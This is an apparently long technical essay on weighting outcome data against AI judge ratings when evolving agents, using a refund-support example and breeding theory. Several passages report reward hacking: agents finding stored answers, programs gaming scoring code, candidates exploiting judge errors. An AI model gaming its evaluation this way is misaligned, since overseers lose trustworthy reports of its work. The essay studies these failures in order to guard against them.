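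Pronesti and colleagues also trained for three times as long with equal stated weights on the checked answer and the learned score. The average learned score rose from 0.65 to 0.91, while accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 76.4% to 74.8% and the answers more than doubled in length. The exploitable part of the learned score kept growing, as we would expect from the ratio formula whenever the checked answer's weight is below 1.

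### The selection index

Plant and animal breeders solved the general version of this problem long ago. A breeder may want heavier grain and shorter stalks, can measure several traits with different reliability, and has to rank the plants by one number. Smith published the solution for plants in 1936 and Hazel extended it to animals in 1943. It is now called the selection index. In matrix form, the weights are

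**b** = **P**⁻¹**Ca**

**P** contains the variances and covariances of the measured scores, noise included, and **C** contains those of their heritable parts. The vector **a** holds the value the breeder places on each heritable part. If everything is normally distributed and the matrices are known, these weights give the highest possible correlation between the index and the merit the breeder wants, and therefore the largest gain in merit from one round of selection (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022, *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*).

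The shop has two scores. The heritable part of O is V, and the heritable part of J is V + B. The shop values the first and puts no value on the second, so **a** = (1, 0). If *c* is the covariance of V and B, and D stands for var(V) × (var(B) + judge noise) − *c*², the formula reduces to

*w*\* = D / (D + (var(V) + *c*) × outcome noise / *n*)

With *c* = 0 this is the earlier result.

The index also lets a shop penalize judge error for its own sake. Suppose the managers would give up half a point of V to avoid one point of B, so that merit is V − 0.5B. In the running example, the best weight then rises from 0.04 to 0.09 with one outcome per agent, and from 0.50 to 0.83 with 25. With 100 outcomes, the judge's weight becomes slightly negative, because the outcomes already give a good estimate of V and a rating higher than they justify is a sign of B.

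Breeders sometimes fix the gain in one trait in advance and maximise merit within that limit. If the shop insists that B must not grow at all, and V and B are independent, the only solution is *w* = 1, which means dropping the judge. This reduces the gain in V by about 3% when each agent has 100 outcomes, and by about three-quarters when each has only one. The loss from removing corruption by weighting alone therefore depends mostly on how much outcome data the shop has.

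### Why the weights go out of date

One of Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa's conditions for a valid index is that its correlation with merit should be at its maximum in every selection cycle. Weights calculated once will not meet this condition for long, because selection changes the variances.

In the example with 25 outcomes per agent, the best weight at the start is 0.50. Selecting the top fifth removes much of the variation in V but little of the variation in B, and makes the two negatively correlated. If the agents only make exact copies of themselves and the distributions stay roughly normal, the best weight is about 0.58 in the second generation and 0.66 in the third. V accounts for less of the remaining differences in the judge's ratings, although the judge is as accurate about any given agent as before. Edits to the copies would change these figures.

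The shop would therefore have to keep re-estimating the matrices. It can estimate the judge noise from repeated ratings of the same transcript, and the outcome noise from the spread among one agent's outcomes. Subtracting these from the observed variances leaves the heritable parts, and the covariance between O and J across agents equals var(V) + *c*. This works only if the outcome measure contains no exploitable error of its own. It also takes many agents, because with 20 of them an estimated correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.2, so the estimate could easily have the wrong sign.

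*Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations*, a simulation study of crop breeding, computes the Smith–Hazel weights from matrices estimated on the breeding candidates themselves. For a second index, in which the breeder states the desired gains and solves for the weights, it re-estimates the correlations between traits in every cycle. An evolutionary loop could do the same in each generation with almost no extra computation. The stated values in **a** may also need revision, since Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa note that in breeding they vary with time and place.

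Some of the breeders' assumptions fit evolving prompts badly. They assume that generations don't overlap, but many systems carry their best candidates over unchanged. They also assume that heritable effects add up, but lines in a prompt interact. These are reasons to treat a calculated weight as a starting point. The advice to put more weight on outcomes as data accumulate and as the population converges seems to depend less on these assumptions than the exact weights do.

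### When pleasing the judge costs value

So far V and B have started out independent. Now take a population in which the agents that impress the judge tend to do the job worse. Let var(V) = 1, var(B) = 4 and their covariance be −1.4. The two relevant covariances are

cov(F, V) = 1 − 1.4 × (1 − *w*)

cov(F, B) = 4 × (1 − *w*) − 1.4

The first is negative when *w* is below about 0.29, so selection makes the agents worse. The second turns negative when *w* is above 0.65, so the judge-pleasing trait shrinks. Between the two thresholds, both traits rise. With a judge noise of 1, 25 outcomes per agent and the top fifth kept, one generation has these effects:

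| Outcome weight | Change in V | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31 | +2.03 |
| 0.2 | −0.12 | +1.76 |
| 0.5 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| 0.65 | +0.59 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.73 | −0.61 |
| 1 | +0.81 | −1.13 |

Neither threshold depends on the noise or on how hard the shop selects. More outcome data would make the changes larger at a given weight, but at *w* = 0.2 the agents would just get worse faster. Their average combined score would still rise, by 1.29 points in this example, because the gain in B outweighs the loss in V. The shop would have to plot the outcome measure separately to have any chance of noticing the decline.

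The formula for independent traits is dangerous here because, with one outcome per agent, it gives *w* = 5/55, or 0.09, which is well below the level at which value starts to fall. The full index does better because it accounts for the covariance of −0.4 between J and V. It gives the judge a negative weight, so a shop that will only consider weights between 0 and 1 should use outcomes alone. The shop should also replace a judge whose ratings are negatively correlated with true value. The covariance may be less extreme in practice, but a designer who doesn't know its sign has a reason to put more weight on outcomes than *w*\*.

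These thresholds also assume errors of ordinary size. A rare trick worth 10 rating points is still worth 2 points at *w* = 0.8, enough to get most of its users selected.

### Effective weight

Selection responds to differences between candidates, so a component's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies. Equal weights therefore don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose the shop's outcome measure is the share of refunds that arrive, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between agents, and the judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points on the same scale. At *w* = 0.5, the judge has ten times the influence of the refund records. Equal influence would require *w* = 0.91.

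A common fix is to divide each component by its own standard deviation before weighting. This helps if the differences between agents are real. If every agent's true rate of delivering refunds is 98% and the 1-point spread is luck, the division gives that luck the same spread as the judge's ratings.

If a component doesn't vary at all, its effective weight is zero, whatever its stated weight. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, shows this in an evolutionary loop where Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks. Half of each candidate's score was the share of visible tests it passed, and the other half was a rating by Claude Opus 4.8, using a ready-made judge from the evaluation package DeepEval with its documented settings. Each run had 12 rounds of eight candidates, and the best two from each round seeded the next. Gozel counted a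 candidate as "diverged" if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a held-out check of whether the program was correct.

One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 candidates diverged. The typical faulty program also merged intervals that don't touch, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. The judge found the responsible line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks.

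Every candidate passed every visible test in every round, so the test half of the score was 0.5 for everyone, and the judge alone decided which two candidates survived. A candidate needed a judge rating of only 0.6 to reach a total score of 0.8. The visible suite had a test for touching intervals, but it used 1–2 and 2–3, which the correct and incorrect programs both merge.

No other weight would have helped. When all candidates have the same O, any *w* below 1 gives the same ranking, and at *w* = 1 they all tie. Under the exponential selection rule, a higher *w* would only weaken selection on the judge's ratings, in effect replacing β with β(1 − *w*). The loop needed a test that some candidates fail. Gozel's held-out suite exposed the bug with its first set of random inputs.

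The experiment provides less evidence about how errors spread. The gap between score and correctness was already present in the first round, so the generator was making this mistake before any selection, and selection then failed to remove it. On a second task, parsing written durations, 37 and 41 candidates diverged in the two populations, but both populations were fully correct by the last round. On the other two tasks, the generator wrote correct code from the start and there was nothing to exploit.

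Records of real use can also stop varying. If all 20 support agents resolve the same share of conversations, that share no longer affects which of them reproduce.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the algebra for a standard method that compares several attempts at one task. If all the attempts earn the same reward, that reward contributes nothing to the update. Pronesti and colleagues point out that when a correctness reward is combined with a learned score, only the learned score affects the update if the answers are all right or all wrong.

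### Judges that answer first

The judge can end up deciding alone, so it matters whether it can be made harder to fool. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied language models that learn grade-school maths by judging their own answers. In a setting that suppressed written reasoning, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When told to work through the problem with the candidate's answer in view, the judge still passed 71.9% of wrong answers. It passed only 1.2% of them when it had to commit to its own answer first and accept only a match.

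A judge that answers each problem independently can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it passes wrong answers no more often than it fails to solve those problems itself. In Zhou's case that limit was 7%. Adding judges was a poor substitute for answering independently, since a panel of three models from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced, even though all three had to agree.

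Developers rarely get this protection by default. Gozel examined 24 judge configurations that ship with eight widely used evaluation frameworks, leaving out three for subjective tasks. None had the judge commit to an answer before seeing the candidate. Nine told it to reason step by step with the candidate already in view, which Zhou found ineffective.

Gozel then repeated the evolutionary runs with a judge that solves each task once before it sees any candidates:

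| Task | Diverged candidates, ordinary judge | Diverged candidates, judge answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the interval task, the change removed the problem, and the final programs were fully correct. On the duration task, it made matters worse in both runs. The judge's parser accepted badly formed durations, so candidates with the same fault matched it and scored well. One population recovered to 95.8% correctness by the last round. The other ended at 66.7%, the same score as the judge's own solution, with an average combined score of 0.99.

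B remains when the judge answers first, but different features contribute to it. A candidate can no longer gain by looking right to the judge, but it can gain by making the same mistake as the judge, and that feature is just as heritable.

Gozel suggests checking beforehand whether the judge can do the tasks itself, by having it solve each task three times and grading the solutions against tests it has never seen. This cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and Haiku in all three. Neither solved the duration task. Haiku was also much harder to fool as an ordinary judge on the interval task, with 4 diverged candidates out of 96, so Opus was the worse judge for that task despite being more expensive.

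The probe also gives reason to doubt the best result. If Opus gets the interval task right only a third of the time and commits to one answer per run, the two clean runs may be partly due to luck, though three attempts are too few to tell.

These results come from four short programming tasks, one generator and one family of judges, with at most two runs per setting for the main comparisons and single runs for the Haiku tests. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The tests' loss of influence follows from the arithmetic of the score, so that finding doesn't depend on the sample size. How often commit-first judging backfires is unknown. For the support agents, commit-first judging would suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether the customer is owed a refund, but it has no clear meaning for questions such as whether the agent was kind.

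### Changing the weight over time

If selection changes the best weight from one generation to the next, a schedule for *w* might beat any fixed value. No published experiment appears to vary *w* over the generations of an evolving population. Nobody seems to have measured, for example, whether it is better to start with the judge's scores and shift weight to outcomes as they arrive, or how much of the corruption that builds up early would survive the shift.

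In tandem selection, an old practice, breeders select on one trait for several cycles and then switch to another. For the shop, this would be an extreme schedule that alternates between *w* = 0 and *w* = 1. Comparisons that Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa cite found that tandem selection improved merit less than selection on an index. Those comparisons assume well-behaved distributions and known weights, and none of the traits was an error that the breeder wanted to keep out.

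Several reinforcement learning methods adjust weights during training. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a small judge model on four rewards, sets a target for each and raises the weight of any reward whose average is below it. It raises weights faster than it lowers them, and keeps them within fixed limits so that no reward dominates or loses its influence. *DVAO* (2026) sets weights according to how much each reward varies between attempts.

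Copying these rules into a loop that mixes outcomes with a judge would be risky. They are designed to keep every reward useful for learning, and they don't separate trustworthy components from corrupt ones. Suppose every agent passes the refund check while the judge's ratings still differ widely. A rule that moves weight away from a component once it reaches its target would shift weight from the refund check to the judge, just when the judge's influence is already greatest. Lowering the weight on the check would also encourage edits that break refunds. A schedule based on the selection index would require estimating how much of each component's variation is true value, which is harder than measuring the variation itself.

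The simulated populations of Eicher would be a convenient place to try such schedules. Eicher has not simulated either of the extensions suggested for future work, but both point in this direction. The term for true value is part of an objective for adversarial models:

maximise (sum of activated test signals) − λ × (sum of true values)

According to Eicher, λ sets the trade-off between signal and value, and at λ = 0 a model optimises purely for the test. Because of the minus sign, a positive λ rewards a model for holding harmful beliefs. The expression therefore describes an opponent the evaluator must withstand, and developers could not use it as a selection rule.

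Ranking candidates by J + λO gives the same order as the weighted sum with *w* = λ / (1 + λ), so λ = 0.25 corresponds to *w* = 0.2 and λ = 1 to *w* = 0.5. A real shop has only O, which is noisy, but a simulation could use the true values directly to show the best that any outcome measure could achieve.

Eicher also proposes a catastrophic loss of fitness for any model with a sufficiently harmful belief. A weighted sum can't do this, because a high enough rating can offset any finite loss on the outcome side. But the penalty would affect only beliefs beyond the harm threshold. Deceptive beliefs in Eicher's simulation have an average value of −0.7, compared with +0.7 for benign ones, so a threshold set to catch disasters would leave most deceptive beliefs in the population.

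## Gates, tie-breakers and other rules that limit the judge

A weighted sum lets an agent make up for poor outcomes with high ratings. Suppose five support agents each handle ten refund requests. The shop counts the refunds that arrive, and the judge rates each agent from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the agents score as follows:

| Agent | Refunds that arrived | Judge's rating | Equal-weight score |
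|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Friendly | 8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Brisk | 8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Soothing | 6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Careless | 5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |

The soothing agent comes first, although four of its ten customers never got their money. Multiplying the two numbers instead of adding them still puts it first, with a score of 0.60. Several other rules limit the effect of a high rating.

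### Ratings as a tie-breaker

Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, gives the example of a program that plays matches in a tournament:

score = matches won + *w* × (points scored / points possible)

Here *w* multiplies the minor signal, so it is not the outcome weight from the previous section. If *w* is below 1, one more win always outranks any number of points. The points help because many programs win the same number of matches, and wins alone don't distinguish a program that narrowly lost its other matches from one that lost them badly.

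Both of Google's signals are measured results, but the shop can put the judge's rating in place of the points. With *w* = 0.5, the ranking becomes:

| Rank | Agent | Refunds + 0.5 × rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thorough | 9.25 |
| 2 | Friendly | 8.35 |
| 3 | Brisk | 8.30 |
| 4 | Soothing | 6.50 |
| 5 | Careless | 5.15 |

The rating now affects only the order of the friendly and brisk agents, which delivered the same number of refunds. This rule is still a weighted sum, with an outcome weight of about 0.95 if both signals run from 0 to 1. The rating can't override the refund count because the largest possible difference in weighted ratings, 0.5, is smaller than one refund. This guarantee fails if ratings have no upper limit or if the outcome has no smallest step, as with money or running time. The shop would have to round such an outcome before applying the rule.

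The rule works badly when luck decides the outcome. Suppose one agent delivers 80% of refunds in the long run and another delivers 70%. With ten requests each, the worse agent finishes ahead 22% of the time and the two tie 18% of the time. Even a perfect judge could affect only the ties. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) gives a similar calculation for three agents whose true accuracies are 70%, 69% and 68%. On 20 questions, the best agent ranks first only 45% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Their system tolerates this noise and accumulates results over many rounds using Elo ratings, as in chess.

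Google Cloud recommends that developers who add metrics together rescale them to comparable ranges, since an unbounded metric would otherwise dominate the sum. It prefers sums to products because products can react too strongly to small changes in a denominator. It also suggests dividing each metric by its value for the starting program, so that every metric begins at 1.0.

That last step equalises the starting values but not the effective weights. In the earlier example, the judge had ten times the influence of the refund records at equal weights. If the refund rate starts at 98% and the rating at 50%, the division raises the judge's influence to about twenty times that of the refund records.

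Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that if one part of a summed score is much easier to raise than the others, AlphaEvolve may concentrate on it and ignore the rest. It suggests lowering that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right. If candidates keep breaking a constraint despite a penalty, it recommends increasing the penalty substantially. If that fails, it recommends adding to the task description that solutions which break the constraint are invalid regardless of score. This instruction influences the model that writes the programs, but it doesn't stop a program that breaks the constraint from scoring well.

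Some candidates raise the score without doing the task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes programs that got a high score from the evaluation function by returning an unexpected type of value. It lists this under "meaningless progress". Google Cloud advises developers to hide the scoring code from the language model and to check winning programs on held-out data.

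Reinforcement learning provides evidence that changing weights is sometimes not enough. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on several rewards at once, including accuracy and a length limit in maths. When one reward was much easier to earn, the models often maximised it whatever its weight. Giving the easy reward only when the hard one had reached a threshold worked better than increasing the hard one's weight. With this rule in place, small adjustments to the weights had more of their intended effect. In the shop, a good rating is probably easier to earn than a refund that arrives.

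### Ratings inside bands

A band lets ratings order the candidates within a group but never move a candidate to another group. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used bands in HERO, a method for training maths models. In HERO, a verifier program marks each answer right or wrong by comparing the final answer with a reference. A reward model, a neural network trained to predict the quality of answers, serves as the judge and gives graded scores.

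For each problem, the model in training writes several answers. HERO splits them by the verifier's mark and rescales the reward-model scores *r* within each group:

marked wrong: −*h* + 2*h* × (*r* − min) / (max − min + ε)

marked right: 1 − *h* + 2*h* × (*r* − min) / (max − min + ε)

The minimum and maximum are those of the group, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and *h* is the half-width of the band. Tao and colleagues write the half-width as α for wrong answers and β for right ones, but set both to the same value, 0.05 or 0.1. With a half-width of 0.05, wrong answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

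The shop can do the same by treating eight refunds as a pass:

| Rank | Agent | Outcome | Rating | Banded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friendly | Pass | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| 2 | Brisk | Pass | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Thorough | Pass | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Soothing | Fail | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Careless | Fail | 0.3 | −0.05 |

The soothing agent could not place higher than fourth, whatever rating the judge gave it. However, the thorough agent falls to third because its ninth refund doesn't count once the agent has passed the gate.

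Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 2,000 problems with answers that a program can check. They then tested it on similar problems and on two sets with answers that are hard to check:

| Training signal | Easy-to-verify tasks | Hard-to-verify tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

GPT-4o graded answers to the hard-to-verify tasks against reference answers, so those scores also depend on an AI judge. When the training problems were also hard to verify, HERO's lead on these tasks was smaller, with a score of 56.5 against 53.7 for the reward model and 54.2 for the verifier.

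An appendix compares HERO with ordinary weighted sums of the two signals. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier, the sums scored 60.2, 61.4 and 60.4 on hard-to-verify tasks, while HERO scored 73.2. The 73.2 is from one of the two test sets, so it isn't comparable with the average of 66.3. The verifier alone scored 61.0 on that set, so adding the reward model through a weighted sum seems to have gained almost nothing. HERO also puts more weight on problems where the reward-model scores vary widely. Without that feature it scored 69.4, so the bands seem to account for about 8 points of its 12-point lead over the best sum.

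These results come from reinforcement learning, where the signals grade single answers and training adjusts one model. The size of the gains may not carry over to a population of agents, but the limit on the judge does, because it follows from the formula. If the shop keeps a fixed top fraction of agents, the width of the bands has no effect, because only the agents' order matters. Under the exponential rule with selection strength 5 and *h* = 0.05, the best-rated passing agent leaves 1.65 times as many offspring as the worst-rated passing agent, which in turn leaves 90 times as many as the best-rated failing agent.

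Borthwick and colleagues used a simple band in an evolutionary system to keep answers within a budget rather than to limit a judge. A correct answer scored 1 if it stayed within budget and 0.9 if it didn't. A wrong answer scored 0. Fewer than 1% of answers went over budget.

As in a weighted sum, the ratings alone determine the order if all candidates have the same outcome. Tao and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the model can still learn from such a group. They also found that grading the wrong answers helped more than grading the right ones. Their reward model was good enough for this. In the median group, it scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time, though in 13.7% of groups it did little better than chance. A judge that gives soothing lines higher scores would be less helpful, because it would rank the soothing agent first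 in a generation where every agent failed.

Bands are also unreliable when the pass-or-fail check behind them is. Tao and colleagues tried three rule-based verifiers on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. The verifiers passed very few wrong answers, but the best recognised only 68.4% of the correct ones and the strictest 10.1%. Even with the best verifier, almost a third of correct answers would end up in the wrong band, and no reward-model score could move them out.

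Judging agents by the shop's outcomes can pass a worse agent or fail a better one. An agent that delivers 80% of refunds in the long run delivers at least eight out of ten only 68% of the time, while one that delivers 70% does so 38% of the time. When the two are compared, the worse agent passes and the better one fails 12% of the time. A good rating could make up for the better agent's bad luck in a weighted sum, but not with a band.

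### Gates

A gate removes every candidate that fails a condition. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a gate in AlphaEvolve, which returns only top-ranked correct programs to its database. A fast program that gives wrong results therefore produces no offspring. In the shop, a gate at eight refunds would remove the soothing and careless agents before the judge's ratings had any effect.

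Gates can stall the search. Suppose that early in a run every agent delivers only 40% of refunds. Each agent has a 1.2% chance of reaching eight out of ten, and in a population of 20 no agent passes in 78% of generations. The gate treats an agent with seven refunds the same as one with none, so selection can't favor the better agent. Google Cloud gives the same warning about pass-or-fail scores and recommends partial credit. The shop should base that credit on the number of refunds, because if it used the judge's ratings, they would determine selection until some agent passed. It could also start with a lower pass mark and raise it as the agents improve.

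Vansh Wahi's field study *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, from September 2026, reports on gates in commercial use. For several months, Wahi ran automatic prompt optimisation for contract analysis, legal compliance review and the assessment of code. The resulting system, PROCTOR, improves a single prompt rather than a population, and it accepts or rejects one set of edits at a time:

apply the edit if *M* = 1 and *T* = 1

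keep it if *R*(new prompt) ≥ *R*(old prompt)

*M* is 1 if the edit passes four mechanical checks. The edit may normally add at most one example and change at most two instructions, it must not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the output format must still work. *T* is the approval of an AI judge that Wahi calls the Teacher, and *R* is the pass rate on the training cases. A mechanical rejection overrides the Teacher's approval.

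The shop might get these results with an agent that starts at a pass rate of 70%:

| Proposed edit | Mechanical checks | Teacher | New pass rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order before replying | Pass | Approves | 76% | Kept |
| Use a warmer greeting | Pass | Approves | 70% | Kept |
| Assure the customer that the matter is settled | Pass | Approves | 61% | Reversed |
| Search the company's files for the answer | Fail | Not asked | Not measured | Rejected |
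| Add three helpful examples | Fail | Not asked | Not measured | Rejected |

The last edit might have helped, but the check on the number of examples stopped it. Something similar happened in PROCTOR, where the instructions for the model that writes the edits allowed three examples but the check allowed only one. Wahi attributes two rejections to mismatches of this kind.

The rule also keeps edits that make no measurable difference, such as the warmer greeting. SkillOpt, a system described in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), accepts an edit only if it beats the best score so far. This stops useless edits from piling up, but one lucky score can block real improvements for a long time.

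PROCTOR's gates rejected or reversed 13 edits over about 50 rounds. The Teacher had approved six of these edits, which had also passed the mechanical checks, but they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six are the study's best evidence for measuring an edit's effect instead of relying on a judge's opinion of its text. However, the measurement isn't always independent of AI judges, because a language model decides whether each answer to the free-form contract tasks passes.

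Wahi recorded eleven ways in which evaluation went wrong and grouped them into four classes:

| Class of failure | One example |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | A judge praised code that silently discarded errors as "defensive" |
| Faults in the metric or scoring program | The program gave a default score to answers it couldn't read |
| Wrong reference labels | An import error marked faulty contracts as compliant |
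| Reward hacking | Agents found stored answers and scored 100%, against 68.1% without file access |

An early version of the system was adjusting the instructions of a judge that rates code from 1 to 5, with the aim of matching reference scores. One edit replaced the entire marking scheme with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the scoring program recorded the default score of 3 every time. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original judge's ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selection rule promoted the broken prompt. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the problem, but also lists the incident among the 13 events credited to the gates, so the gates may have stopped only 12.

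The wrong labels did more direct damage. An import program looked for a specific piece of text in each human review and, if it was missing, labelled the contract compliant. One contract labelled this way lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission and was marked wrong, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from its prompt. A gate on the pass rate can't prevent this, because the agent's answers match the labels more often without those rules.

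Wahi also tried to improve the code judge, but four rounds of changes to its marking scheme brought no lasting gain. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the scheme unchanged, raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. A model calibrated on human ratings had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code projects, so these figures mostly measure agreement with another model.

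Wahi also admits that all the agents and judges came from one model family, that each pass rate came from a single run, and that most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases. The Teacher is an AI judge with the usual faults. The optimiser can revise a rejected edit up to three times after seeing the Teacher's objections, so it may learn to satisfy the Teacher rather than improve the prompt. Wahi leaves the comparison with a control optimiser to a companion paper. In the largest run, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and 10.5 on 19 held-out cases, but no gate intervened. The study therefore shows what the gates caught, but not how much they improved the final prompts.

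### Pareto selection

Pareto selection doesn't require the shop to choose a weight or a pass mark. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes the lack of user-chosen settings as the method's main advantage, but notes that the front often contains many candidates.

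The final column of this table shows how often each of the five agents would become a parent under a rule from GEPA, a widely used system for evolving prompts:

| Agent | Refunds | Rating | On the front? | Chance of selection as parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 9 | 0.5 | Yes | 50% |
| Friendly | 8 | 0.7 | Yes | 0% |
| Brisk | 8 | 0.6 | No, friendly dominates it | 0% |
| Soothing | 6 | 1.0 | Yes | 50% |
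| Careless | 5 | 0.3 | No, all the others dominate it | 0% |

The front keeps agents that excel on either signal. This can be useful because a later edit might combine the soothing agent's manner with the thorough agent's habit of checking orders. But the soothing agent would stay on the front even if none of its refunds arrived, because another agent would need a rating at least as high to dominate it.

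GEPA doesn't normally compare a judge with an outcome measure. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records each prompt's score on every validation task and finds the best prompts for each task. The system removes dominated prompts and picks a parent at random from the rest, weighting each prompt by the number of tasks on which it is best or tied for best. A new prompt must beat its parent on a small batch of tasks before it joins the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score. According to *Beneath the Surface* (2026), this way of choosing parents can preserve specialist prompts that an overall score would miss.

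*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that metrics can take the place of tasks. The percentages in the table follow from its sampling rule if the refund count and the rating are the only two metrics. The soothing agent leads on one and gets half the draws. The friendly agent gets none because it leads on neither, although it may be the best compromise. If the shop treated each of the ten refunds as a separate metric, the soothing agent's share would fall well below half. The number of metrics of each kind therefore acts like a weight, even though nobody has set one.

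Other Pareto methods also protect extreme candidates. When the front is too large to keep in full, NSGA-II, a standard algorithm, prefers candidates far from their neighbours. *Enhancing Diversity in Multi-objective Feature Selection* (2024) explains that NSGA-II assigns an infinite distance to the candidates at the ends of each measure, which include the one with the highest rating. Dominance-resistant solutions are candidates that are very poor on one measure but hard to dominate because of another. *Weak Pareto Boundary* (2025) cites several studies of them, including one on the dilemma between removing them and keeping useful extremes.

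The shop can avoid the problem by applying a gate first. With a minimum of eight refunds, only the thorough and friendly agents remain on the front.

Ranking the measures by priority, as a tie-breaker does, may also harm the results less than one would expect. *Fair Feature Selection* (2023) compared a Pareto algorithm with one that considers its two goals in order of priority. In most cases neither algorithm's solutions dominated the other's, but when one did, it was more often the priority-based algorithm. Neither goal was a rating from an unreliable judge, so the result shows only that a fixed order of priority need not lead to worse compromises.

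### Clipping and very large judge errors

Clipping means counting ratings only up to a fixed maximum. It matters most when the judge's scale has no upper limit. Suppose an ordinary agent has a rating of 0 and finds a trick that raises it. The trick adds this much to the agent's combined score:

| Rating gained from the trick | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.8 | *w* = 0.8, ratings clipped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
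| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 25 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 0.6 |

Giving the judge a smaller weight shrinks all its errors by the same factor, so a large enough error still outweighs everything else. It also doesn't remove the danger from heavy-tailed errors, under which the survivors of very strict selection can be no better than average. If errors ten times as large are a thousand times as rare, they still are after every error is multiplied by 0.2.

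Kwa and colleagues note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that capping the reward prevents the collapse they describe. They also warn against capping only the average reward, because in their reinforcement learning setting a model could then come close to the best possible score while being no more useful than the original model. This suggests that the shop should cap each conversation's rating before averaging.

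Reward-model scores can grow very large. When Tao and colleagues trained on a reward model's scores for problems that the verifier couldn't check, the average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps. Accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% to almost zero. HERO's bands would limit the effect of such scores, but because the highest score in a group sets the scale, one enormous score would push all the others to the bottom of the band and erase the differences between them. A fixed cap doesn't have this weakness.

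Even after clipping, the trick adds 0.6 in the table, so it can spread slowly through the population. Agents above the cap all receive the same rating, so only their outcomes can separate them. If a few agents really are far better than the rest, the cap hides part of their advantage.

A gate limits the damage in a different way, by requiring survivors to meet a certain standard on outcomes. In the earlier example with 25 outcomes per agent, selecting the top fifth by an equally weighted sum raised V by 0.99 and B by 0.49. The shop could instead keep the 40% of agents with the best outcomes, then the half of those the judge rates higher. This also leaves a fifth of the agents, but raises V by about 0.93 and B by about 0.48. The weighted sum is slightly better when errors are of ordinary size.

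Now suppose that huge errors, unrelated to true value, determine the judge's ratings. The gain in V under the weighted sum shrinks towards zero as the errors grow, but under the gate V still rises by 0.56, because the agents that pass average that much above the population. This guaranteed gain depends on the amount of outcome data, and falls to 0.14 with one outcome per agent instead of 25.

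## Using scarce outcomes to check and correct the judge

Weighted sums, bands and gates score each agent on its own outcomes, so they help little when an agent has only one or two. The shop can also use scarce outcomes to check the judge. It measures outcomes for some agents or conversations, finds where the judge's ratings are wrong, and corrects the ratings of the rest.

### Evolution control

Engineers faced this problem long before AI judges existed. Simulating the airflow around one candidate turbine blade can take more than ten hours, so engineers who evolve blades train a faster, approximate model on earlier simulations and use it to score most of the candidates. Jin warns in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* that the search is then very likely to end at a false optimum, a design that is best according to the approximate model but not according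 to the simulation. The model's error does the same damage as B does in the shop.

Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff proposed a remedy called evolution control, first in *On Evolutionary Optimization with Approximate Fitness Functions* (2000) and then in a longer 2002 study. The search uses the true evaluation for some candidates in each generation, or for every candidate in some generations. *Approximate fitness functions*, a patent from their employer, Honda Research Institute Europe, gives the number of true evaluations their experiments needed. The main test was a standard mathematical function of 12 variables with many local minima. Each generation had 12 candidates, three of which became parents, and the results are averages over ten runs.

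| Candidates given the true evaluation | Number needed out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Random picks | 9 or more |
| The best according to the model | 8 or more |
| The best, with the model retrained on the results | About 6 |

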